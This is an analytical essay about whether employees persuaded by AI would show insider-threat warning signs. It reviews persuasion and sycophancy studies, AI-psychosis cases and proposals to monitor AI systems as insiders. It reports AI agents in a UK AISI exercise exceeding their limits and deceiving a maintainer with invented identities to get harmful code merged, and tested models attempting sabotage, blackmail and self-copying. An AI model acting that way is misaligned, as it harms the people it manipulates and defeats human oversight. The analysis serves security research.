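Some human spies have shown few warning signs. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, passed secrets to Cuba from 1985 until her arrest in 2001, and Spyscape's *The Queen of Cuba, Part 1* attributes this largely to ideological fervour. Her career did not suffer, and the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005) includes a picture of her receiving an intelligence award from George Tenet, then the deputy director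 of central intelligence. According to The Washington Times (2003), she first came under suspicion in 1994, but investigators could not prove anything and she continued spying for years. Montes shows that a convinced insider can look like a model employee. But her work for a foreign service gave investigators a human relationship to look for, which an insider persuaded by an AI might not have.

### How well AI persuades ordinary people

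The case that few signs would appear depends on AI being able to change the minds of people who have no special reason to listen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

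The AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though the researchers let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. The AI had a clear advantage in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined, so the result doesn't seem to depend on an unusually suggestible minority.

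The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can deliver. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders had made things up. An employee who relies on an assistant for facts about the company's own systems might find it just as hard to tell whether the assistant had made things up.

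These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation would therefore probably do little to explain what an employee does months later. An assistant that someone uses every day could repeat and extend its arguments, but the experiments did not test whether repetition makes a belief last.

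*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people of things that are almost certainly false. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points.

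In the fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models with their default safety settings. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists an instruction to mislead, but that resistance might not help against a misaligned AI, which would mislead people for its own reasons.

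Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut its effect to 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues think the model was still misleading people by selecting and arranging true statements. That seems more worrying for an employer than false claims, because most companies have enough real shortcuts and delays to supply a one-sided account of their safety record. But when a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims straight afterwards, belief fell below its starting level. Because everyone the AI had misled was corrected so soon, we don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

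### What flattery adds

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, might make gradual persuasion easier by building trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also had 800 participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical AI. Those who talked with the flattering AI rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

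*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a similar effect on reasoning. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule with an AI's help, and a popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but no closer to the answer. Lena might likewise have become surer of her worries about testing simply because the assistant kept agreeing with her.

But confidence does not always lead to more extreme choices. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) presented 1,500 people with decisions about money, fairness and public policy, using 30 decisions in total. They asked people which way they were leaning before some of them consulted an AI. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking with it moved people away from that leaning by an average of 0.22 standard deviations.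 Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite. Even an AI instructed to flatter more did not move people further in the direction they already favoured, compared with people who had no AI.

This is probably because the AI's information had more effect than its flattery. That is reassuring about ordinary assistants, which aren't pursuing a particular outcome, but less so about a misaligned AI, which could choose the information as well as the compliments. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that flattery alone would lead a contented employee to break the rules.

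In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Those with a sycophantic AI became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend measurably less time with others. A colleague watching for signs of withdrawal, such as skipped team lunches, would probably have seen no difference. Three weeks is short, though, and people who develop a strong emotional reliance on an AI may behave differently.

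### An attempt on a real person

In July 2026, AI agents targeted real people whose help they needed during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the limits of the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

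A maintainer is much like an insider, because other people trust them to decide what goes into the software. The agent did not need the maintainer to have a debt, grudge or foreign tie to make its approach. The attempt failed because someone examined the code and did not trust it. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

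The incident is weak evidence about persuasion over months. The agent was a stranger applying pressure for a few days at most, and it tried to deceive the maintainer rather than win them over to a cause. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally prevent misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI could not say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone, so the idea that an AI might try to manipulate a person with trusted access is no longer purely hypothetical.

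### From a changed opinion to a betrayal

People risk nothing by agreeing with a policy and very little by signing a petition, but betraying an employer can end a career and, where secrets are involved, lead to prison. Critics can reasonably say that an AI's success in persuading people to agree or sign is almost no evidence of whether it could persuade them to betray an employer.

Some experiments support this case. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between AI's effect on people's attitudes and its effect on whether they signed. Packing a conversation with facts worked well on attitudes but was the least effective strategy for getting signatures. Costello and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory. The three models that raised belief in the theory did not clearly increase the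 share of people willing to post in its favour. People seem to be more careful about what they do in public than about what they believe.

The evidence that AI can get people to give money is somewhat better. In the debating study's last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later and detected no remaining effect. The original gifts were also small, and participants gave them openly to a cause most people approve of.

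Those who expect few signs can partly answer this by pointing to the petition study, in which AI had the most effect on the behaviour of people who already sympathised with the cause. Goal-framed persuasion is aimed at such people. An AI would only have to persuade a loyal engineer who already cares about safety that one irregular approval serves it, not turn her against her company. The reluctance that Costello and colleagues found might also matter less inside an organisation, since quietly doing an assistant a favour does not expose a person to ridicule the way posting a conspiracy theory does. But the employee might fear dismissal far more than ridicule.

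Gradual requests also make each step smaller. Lena was never asked to betray anyone, and the final approval was only a little worse than sharing the report. This makes the mechanism plausible, but no one has tested whether it extends from petitions to knowing breaches of security, and a realistic test would be hard to run without putting people's jobs at risk. The objection is much weaker when an AI uses deception, because it then only needs to be believed.

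An AI might also succeed by trying many people. Suppose that only one employee in 2,000 would go as far as Lena did. An AI that talked with 10,000 employees would find about five such people on average, but each of the other 9,995 would have a reason to report it. Small requests lower that risk, because an employee who declines to share a document with an assistant may not think the request worth mentioning.

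## The case that different signs would appear

People who expect different signs think insider-threat programs would miss an insider persuaded by an AI because the programs look for other signs. Such a person may change without acquiring debts, enemies or foreign friends. They might talk to the AI late into the night, stop mentioning it to colleagues, and start to worry about what will happen to it. Even cleared staff, who must report close ties with foreign nationals, have no clear duty to report an equally strong bond with an AI.

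On this view, an insider's finances and travel might look normal, but persuasion would still leave some trace. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public who used chatbots. It indicates roughly how common the proposed signs are, but not whether they tend to come before a betrayal.

### What the signs might be

The table lists seven candidates. Each has at least one innocent explanation that is far more likely than betrayal.

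| Possible sign | What someone might notice | An innocent reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of private conversation | Long sessions on matters unrelated to work | Curiosity, or a family problem |
| Emotional reliance | The person turns to the AI first for comfort or advice | Loneliness or illness |
| Withdrawal from colleagues | Missed lunches and shorter conversations | A new baby, or a dull team |
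| Concealed use | Evasive answers about a chatbot | Embarrassment |
| Distress when a company retires a model | Grief or anger that seems too strong for the loss of a tool | Fondness for a familiar product |
| New beliefs about the AI's rights or mission | Talk of the AI as a being that needs protection | A sincere opinion on an open question |
| The AI's phrasing in the person's own writing | Messages that sound like the AI, or speak on its behalf | Using AI to draft emails |

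Colleagues could see some of these signs, such as missed lunches or a new way of writing. Emotional reliance on the AI shows most clearly in the conversations with it, which colleagues don't normally read.

### Reliance and hours of use

Emotional reliance is the best-measured of these signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from real use of ChatGPT that about 0.15 per cent of active users and 0.03 per cent of messages in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The company looked for patterns such as an exclusive attachment that came at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* notes that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, so 0.15 per cent represents over a million people a week.

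The estimates are rough. OpenAI warns that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its figures may change significantly as its methods improve. Its system also has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. The figures are weekly, so they don't show how many people become reliant over a year, and they don't cover people who rely on another company's chatbot.

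OpenAI was also trying to reduce reliance. In one of its examples, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace them. A misaligned AI looking for an accomplice would have good reason to encourage the attachment instead, so reliance might be more common among the people it targeted than among ChatGPT users in general.

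To study how reliance relates to use, an earlier project by OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussions of AI consciousness. Heavy use may have caused some of their problems, but people who already had problems may also have used ChatGPT more.

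OpenAI reported that personal conversations with an AI were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less emotional dependence. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. This is surprising, since one might expect people to grow attached to an AI by confiding in it. If the result holds more widely, an engineer who spends all day asking a work assistant technical questions could become dependent on it without discussing anything private.

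That would make reliance on an AI harder to notice. Time spent with an AI is a weak sign of reliance unless the conversations have moved away from work. Pet names or long discussions of the AI's feelings would be stronger signs, but someone would have to read the conversations to find them.

The evidence that these insiders would withdraw from colleagues is weaker. Ibrahim et al. found no measurable sign of withdrawal in their three-week experiment. But OpenAI's description of emotional reliance includes neglected relationships, so the most severe cases might well involve visible withdrawal. OpenAI's published rate does not separate those cases from milder attachment.

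### Secrecy and the loss of a model

It is hard to measure how many people hide their use of an AI, because those who hide it well are not counted. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a hypothetical security chief at an AI company who comes to rely on its AI for emotional support, hides this from his colleagues and sleeps badly because he fears losing it. The example shows only what some researchers consider plausible. His secret reliance on the AI is a new kind of sign. Tiredness is a familiar one, and a colleague who noticed it would probably think first of a sick child or a deadline.

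Levy and colleagues surveyed eight experts, who disagreed over whether emotional bonds of this kind would be an effective way to persuade people. This small survey of opinion leaves open whether programs should treat attachment to an AI as a risk at all.

Attachment to a model may be easiest to see when the model is retired. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with many devoted users, led to protests under the name Keep4o. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words. The essay is a weak source because its author wrote it with AI assistance and mentions the protests only as background to a different argument. If the account is accurate, the threats would be serious, but they don't show how most of the protesters behaved.

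The protesters were customers, and customers can legitimately complain about a withdrawn product. An employee who felt as strongly might be able to copy the model or delay its retirement. The employee's anger at the company would also be an ordinary grievance, which colleagues might notice even if they knew nothing about the attachment. But an employee who had decided to save the model secretly would have good reason not to protest.

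The person might also show no distress because they do not feel that the AI has gone. Some users think of their companion as a persona that can outlast a particular model. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an account of such users posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that most large models could keep a persona going once a user had become involved with it. Someone who believes that their companion has moved to another service has less reason to be distressed.

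### New beliefs and borrowed words

Lopez also gives the fullest description of people who take up an AI's cause. She set out to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had lost touch with reality, and looked through hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. She concluded that psychosis was the exception, and that more commonly a chatbot persona claimed to have woken up and its user began to spread its messages.

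She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase that April, mostly among people using GPT-4o. Typically, a user with an ordinary or long-dormant Reddit account would report having "awakened" an AI. The user would then introduce it on several forums about AI sentience with a long statement in which the persona described its own consciousness. The user posted less and less about earlier interests. Soon the user and the AI were writing almost every comment together, with the AI clearly writing most of the text. Some users described themselves and the persona as a "dyad" and signed their posts with a shared symbol.

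In replies to readers, Lopez said she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit. She guessed the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. At that point she had searched only about half of the communities in one directory, and she admitted she was not very organised about collecting data.

This is the closest the evidence on attachment comes to showing an AI recruiting people. These users gave up their time and changed how they presented themselves in public to promote something a chatbot had written. But what they did was legal and mostly harmless, and posting a manifesto is very different from copying a secret file.

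If an employee changed in this way, colleagues might well notice. Someone who used to write about football or programming would now write almost only about an AI, in a voice not quite their own. Lopez thought that most of these users felt energised and hopeful, as if they belonged to the start of a new era. Insider-threat programs expect a disgruntled employee, so software that searches messages for disgruntlement might miss an insider who is cheerful about a mission.

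The AI's phrasing is a weak sign without that change of subject, because many people use AI to draft their emails and will sound like one whatever they believe. A program would learn more from what the messages claim, for example that an AI has asked the writer to speak for it. A list of words to search for would also go out of date quickly. The personas of 2025 often wrote about spirals, but one reader of the post argued that similar elements had existed earlier and would recombine in another form if developers removed this one.

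Lopez looked for people who post on behalf of an AI, so she was bound to find people who do so openly. Another reader suggested that covert influence might often serve an AI's aims better. A misaligned AI that needed its user to be discreet would presumably discourage them from publishing manifestos. The public cases may therefore show what happens when nobody is trying to hide the relationship.

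Readers also disputed Lopez's judgment that most of the personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. One called it deeply unsupported. Lopez said she hoped to do more rigorous research. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, says that discussion of "parasitic" AI had been fairly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. An insider-threat program would also need to predict whether people who post for an AI are more likely than others to break rules for one.

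One reader suggested that the users might have been motivated by misguided altruism, seeing themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow beings in a precarious position. Lopez replied that an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged, also drove them. Both motives could matter in an insider, who may feel morally obliged to protect an AI they believe can suffer, or may feel specially chosen and decide that the usual rules no longer apply. But plenty of people hold views about AI rights for their own reasons, and some readers of the post defended such views. An employer that treated the opinion itself as a warning sign would mostly flag people who had thought about a hard question for themselves.

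One person who replied to Lopez reported becoming more talkative, energetic and suggestible, and hardly needing food, over roughly three months of intense involvement with a chatbot. Anyone might have noticed these changes. Another reader said they sounded like a textbook manic episode and urged the person to see a psychologist. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that severe cases could produce familiar signs as well as new ones. A manager who noticed the familiar signs would have a reason to offer help, even without knowing that an AI was involved.

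### Watching the AI as well

If the signs appear in the insider's relationship with an AI, an employer could examine the AI's side of that relationship. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that organisations should treat the AI itself as a possible insider. Their memorandum covers AI models that government agencies and contractors use for sensitive work. It was published in June 2026 by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models can deceive people and evade safety tests.

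The argument is that AI models now have the kind of access that makes a person an insider. The US military runs some on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users. In tests, models have shown early forms of harmful behaviour, including sabotage, blackmail and attempts to copy themselves elsewhere. Yet most existing rules define an insider as a person, so insider-threat programs leave out AI models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the conditions where agencies will use them, monitoring them continuously and adding controls to limit the harm if monitoring fails.

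They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a test may not misbehave in ordinary use. They go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, because a model has no bank account or family for a background check to examine. But their practical point doesn't depend on that comparison. An employer cannot see whether an employee's loyalties have changed, but it can record what its AI systems tell that employee.

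The memorandum is mostly about what a model might do by itself. Its main examples do not include persuading an employee to help, although blackmail comes close. Continuous monitoring could still cover persuasion if someone decided to look for it. In the invented case of Lena, a record of the assistant's requests would have given more warning than her behaviour did.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, observed that few specialists in personnel security were thinking about AI insiders and few AI experts were thinking about insider risk. They suggested describing human and AI insiders by the same characteristics, including how far someone else directs their actions and how well they conceal them. They also noted that most known human insiders turn against an organisation after joining it. This supports looking for changes during employment, such as a growing reliance on an AI, that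 a check at hiring could not find.

A recent exercise shows how easily even people who are worried about misaligned AI can overlook its influence on staff. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case concerns RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wanted to use an AI agent to write its software, and the case considered whether the agent might secretly pursue its own aims.

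The team compared its draft with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority and found that the case had not considered the AI's potential "malign influence" over employees. A separate list of unresolved objections included the possibility that continued use of the agent would change employees' behaviour in ways no one could foresee. Barrett and colleagues thought that neither more evidence nor better arguments could settle that objection.

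The omission is weak evidence of how often real safety cases leave out persuasion. Four people worked on the trial for 12 weeks, mainly to test a method for judging whether decision-makers understand a system, and they did not intend to produce a complete case. But they found the gap by consulting guidance about people, which suggests that researchers in the two fields Martin and Mercer describe could learn from each other.

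Monitoring the AI would not catch everything. An employer's records would not include conversations with a chatbot on an employee's own phone. Even with records, a reader may not know which of the AI's statements are misleading. Levy and colleagues found that an automated judge was generally good at recognising manipulation on factual questions when it had the source documents, but could not do so without them. Lena's assistant told her that her manager was under pressure to release the product, and nobody could tell from the conversation alone whether this was a fair summary or a deliberate distortion.

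Slow persuasion would be even harder to detect. OpenAI says that signals that a user may be at risk of self-harm or of harming others can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversations. An AI that asked for one small favour a month would leave similar signals and would have a motive to keep them faint.

### Who would show these signs

The main weakness of the new signs is that most people who show them will never harm their employer. There is no evidence that more than a tiny fraction of the people in OpenAI's estimate would steal or sabotage anything for ChatGPT. The problem is worse at an AI company, where half the signs in the table could describe a conscientious researcher. Staff there use AI all day, some of them study whether AI systems could be conscious, and many will have a favourite model that they are sorry to lose.

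A combination of signs might mean more than any one of them. An employee who talks to an AI for hours, hides it, and starts opposing the model's retirement for reasons they will not discuss seems more worrying than someone who merely uses it a lot. This is a reasonable guess, but it has the same weakness as the guesses behind the older indicators. Neither OpenAI's estimates nor Lopez's cases include what people later did at work.

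The signs may also differ less from the usual ones than this view supposes. OpenAI found a link between chatbot use and wellbeing in some groups, including people with a stronger tendency to become attached in relationships and people who saw the AI as a possible friend. If loneliness or loss usually comes before attachment to an AI, a program that already offered support after a death or divorce might reach such people before the AI did.

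An employee whom an AI had convinced of the employer's wrongdoing would be harder to spot. This person need not love the AI, believe it is conscious or mind when a newer model replaces it. They might see it as a well-informed colleague who helped them see what the company was hiding. Of the signs on the list, they would probably show only long conversations about the company's safety record, which a diligent safety engineer could also have.

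The new signs would help least in cases of deception. An engineer may run a harmful script in good faith simply because they trust the assistant, and they may have good reason to trust it. Martin and Mercer point out that people may trust an AI too much because it is usually right, which could let one very damaging lie go unnoticed. Such trust looks like competent use of a good tool, and employers generally encourage it.

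## Does AI persuasion work only on people already in trouble?

Insiders persuaded by an AI would probably show the usual warning signs, such as debt, divorce or a grudge, if AI could persuade only people in crisis. Those signs might be absent if it could also persuade people whose lives are going well.

AI systems have changed the opinions of ordinary volunteers in experiments, but those volunteers risked almost nothing. People who took real risks after long conversations with a chatbot are better evidence, although there is no sign that any of them was helping a misaligned AI. Two of them, a Google engineer and a young man who set out to kill the Queen, left unusually full records. Researchers have also collected cases of psychosis among chatbot users. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with hallucinations or delusions, which are false beliefs that a person keeps despite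 clear evidence against them.

### An engineer who believed the model

Blake Lemoine is the closest known case to an insider persuaded by an AI. In autumn 2021, as a software engineer at Google, he began testing an unreleased language model called LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language. While talking with LaMDA, he came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. He presented his case to Google executives in April 2022. The company reviewed it and told him the evidence did not support him. In June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. Days later he published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA, and The Washington Post reported his story. Google dismissed him in July.

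Lemoine also said that LaMDA asked him to find it a lawyer, and that he invited one to his home to talk with it. If so, an employee gave an outsider access to his company's unreleased model at the model's request, which is the kind of act insider-threat programs are meant to detect.

But nobody has shown that LaMDA meant to recruit him, and the transcript gives little reason to think so. Lemoine told the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. The model agreed. A language model could easily give that answer to a leading question without having any aim of its own. Lemoine had also combined several sessions into one transcript and edited some of his own questions, though he said he had not edited the model's answers.

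Of the four families of indicators, only grievance clearly appears in the public accounts of his case. They describe no debts, sudden wealth or suspicious foreign contacts, and no bereavement or other personal crisis leading up to his claims. He had accused Google of religious discrimination, and he told The New York Times that he had given documents about it to a US senator's office the day before his suspension. It isn't clear how much of this grievance came before his belief in LaMDA and how much the company's reaction to that belief added to it.

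Shaw and Sellers might also point to his past, because earlier rule-breaking is one of the predispositions in their model. In 2005 an Army court-martial sent him to prison for refusing orders in protest at the Iraq War. But he refused openly and for reasons of conscience, much as he later acted at Google. A reviewer could see this history as a sign of either unreliability or unusual honesty.

Lemoine told his managers at Google what he believed and why, so the company did not have to infer it. He said people there asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist recently and suggested mental health leave. There is no public evidence that he was ill. His case suggests that a technically skilled person employed to look for a model's faults can form a strong belief about it without visible collapse in the rest of his life. But this is only one case, and it became public because he wanted it to.

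### An intruder at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was holding a loaded crossbow and told an officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that he had exchanged thousands of sexually explicit messages with it.

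Chail had tried to become an insider. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), he applied in early 2021 to the Ministry of Defence Police, the Army, the Royal Marines and the Royal Navy, and started an application to the Grenadier Guards. The Ministry of Defence Police turned him down, and he dropped the other applications. He later admitted that he had made some of the applications to get close to the royal family, and the judge was sure this was true. To a recruiter, he would have looked like any other teenager who wanted a uniformed job. Chail thought he would probably not have committed the offence if the Ministry of Defence Police had hired him.

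The order of events makes it very unlikely that the AI gave him the idea. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the British troops' massacre of Indians at Amritsar in 1919. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He did not join Replika until 2 December.

Sarai's replies then pushed him both towards the attack and away from it. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said it did not. On 22 December it reassured him that he could go after his target earlier than planned. But it had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he gave himself up because he remembered this, and Hilliard accepted his explanation. A chatbot that gave its user whatever he seemed to want at that moment might well produce both kinds of reply. Two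 of the psychiatrists who gave evidence, including the one instructed by the prosecution, thought the chatbot's support might have encouraged him.

The table sets out which signs other people could have seen before the arrest and which only became known later.

| Family | What others could have seen beforehand | What police, doctors and the court learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Stressors | His twin sister left for university, his grandmother died, and he struggled to find settled work. His family noticed that he lacked energy | Hopelessness, a wish to die, and an account of childhood sexual abuse |
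| Grievances | He seemed angry and frustrated | His anger about Amritsar and, in one psychiatrist's view, about his rejections by the military |
| Foreign contacts | A family trip to Amritsar in 2018 | No sign of a foreign recruiter or accomplice |
| Lifestyle and money | No debts or unexplained wealth on record | A crossbow delivered to a workplace, a metal mask made at a forge, a search for a gun on the dark web, and his relationship with Sarai |

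Chail was clearly in trouble before he met Sarai, which supports those who expect the usual signs. But bereavement, loneliness and difficulty finding work were not unusual for a 19-year-old in 2021. According to Hilliard, early that year Chail was living at home, able to work, and not causing the concern people might expect about someone losing touch with reality. The evidence that would have alarmed his family was in his journal, purchases and phone. When he left for Windsor, he told them he was about to start training with the Royal Marines.

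Even experts who had seen that evidence disagreed about Chail's condition. The judge, Hilliard, heard psychiatric evidence over six days. Two of the three psychiatrists believed that Chail had been psychotic, and the third thought he was an isolated and naive young man who could tell fantasy from reality. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, and possibly as early as September, but that he had thought of killing the Queen before he became psychotic. He also found that Chail was autistic and had mild to moderate depression. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning with treatment in a secure hospital.

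In this case, an AI seems to have strengthened the intentions of someone who already wanted to act. The case cannot show whether the same conversations would have persuaded a contented person who had no plan.

### RAND's collection of cases

RAND, an American research organisation, considered the security risk from such cases in *Manipulating Minds*. The report examines what it calls AI-induced psychosis, in which chatbots may cause or worsen delusions. Its leading explanation is a loop in which a sycophantic AI confirms a vulnerable user's beliefs, the user expresses them more strongly, and the AI agrees again.

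Accounts of RAND's evidence differ. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that RAND found 49 documented cases and that about half of the people had previous mental health conditions. Mehr News' Persian-language summary, *روانپریشی ناشی از چتباتها چیست؛ چه افرادی آسیبپذیرتر اند*, gives the number as 43 and says the cases came mainly from media reports and AI incident databases. RAND's list of key findings gives no figure but says that most of those affected had earlier mental health conditions or delusions, and that a minority "might have had no prior mental health concerns." "About half" and "most" could both be right if some people had earlier delusions that were never diagnosed.

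A journalist who mentions no earlier illness may not have known about one. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis, warns that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia, for example. He adds that even when an AI seems to have triggered new symptoms, the person has often been staying up all night and avoiding other people, both of which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. The share of RAND's cases with no earlier problem is therefore probably lower than press reports suggest, though it's impossible to say by how much.

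Most of the cases were not fatal. Mehr News lists outcomes such as stopping medication, becoming isolated, changing personality and going into psychiatric hospital. Relatives would probably notice most of these, and a manager might notice some. People commonly believed that they had a mission to save others, were being persecuted, or had a supernatural connection with the AI. An employee who believed in such a mission might be willing to break rules for it, but nothing in the published summaries suggests that anyone in the collection stole secrets for an AI.

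RAND thinks chatbots that accidentally reinforce delusions are unlikely to do much damage to national security. Such cases would probably be few, and they would not be concentrated among people in sensitive positions. RAND is more worried about a foreign adversary or a severely misaligned AI deliberately targeting particular people. Kiplinger describes a hypothetical example from RAND's report in which a targeted person comes to believe that a chatbot is sentient and must be listened to.

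This distinction limits what the 43 or 49 cases can show. In most of them, as far as anyone knows, the user had found the chatbot on their own and the chatbot had no particular goal. People with earlier problems may have been more likely to have the conversations that led to trouble. A misaligned AI trying to get someone to open a secure system would have to choose from the people who could open it, whatever their mental health. It might pick the most vulnerable of them, but the group could be very small.

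RAND recommends training in digital literacy and resilience for "high-value and high-risk populations" who have no known history of psychosis, for instance in the military. This suggests that RAND doesn't think a clean medical record is enough to protect someone.

### What hospital records add

Medical records avoid some of the problems of press reports because clinicians have examined the patients. For the newest study, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026, researchers searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI and wanted to know how common these delusions were, according to *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026).

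According to *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean account of the study, the researchers searched 578,058 records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words connected with AI, kept the patients who had a diagnosis of psychosis, and read those records themselves. This left 73 patients. The researchers judged that chatbot use had made psychotic symptoms worse in 28 of them, or 0.013 per cent of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care at the centre. This amounts to fewer than one new case a month.

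The researchers sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's role. Torous and his colleagues had earlier proposed four such roles in *The Lancet*. An AI can be a catalyst that sets off symptoms, an amplifier of distorted ideas the person already has, a co-author that helps build the delusion in conversation, or the object of the delusion. Lee reports that the chatbot was an amplifier in 18 cases and a catalyst in three. Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that it was a co-author in one case and that the three catalyst cases involved people who had previously been healthy. Chail would probably count as an amplifier case, although Sarai also became part of his delusion.

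On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the patients already had distorted ideas, which the chatbot made worse, and only about one in ten had no symptoms beforehand. This supports the view that AI mostly affects people already in trouble.

But the difficulty was often not on record. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 17 of the 28 patients (61 per cent) were having their first episode of psychosis. A check of their medical history would have found no earlier psychotic episode, even if they had already begun to develop strange ideas. Of another 17 patients, who used chatbots for everyday purposes, only about 18 per cent were in a first episode. The groups are so small that classifying a few patients differently would change the percentages considerably.

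Kommersant also reports that the 28 did not differ from the other psychiatric patients in the usual markers of serious mental illness: how often they had been in hospital, taken psychiatric medication or attempted suicide. They were younger, and doctors had more often recorded their psychosis as "unspecified". The study did not include healthy people in ordinary jobs, so it can't show how the 28 differed from them.

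This result and RAND's finding that most people had earlier conditions can both be true, because the two studies counted different things. Someone with a long history of depression could have a first psychotic episode at 30. RAND would count that person as having an earlier condition, while the Vanderbilt researchers would count a first episode. Neither figure measures how many people were completely well before they began talking to an AI.

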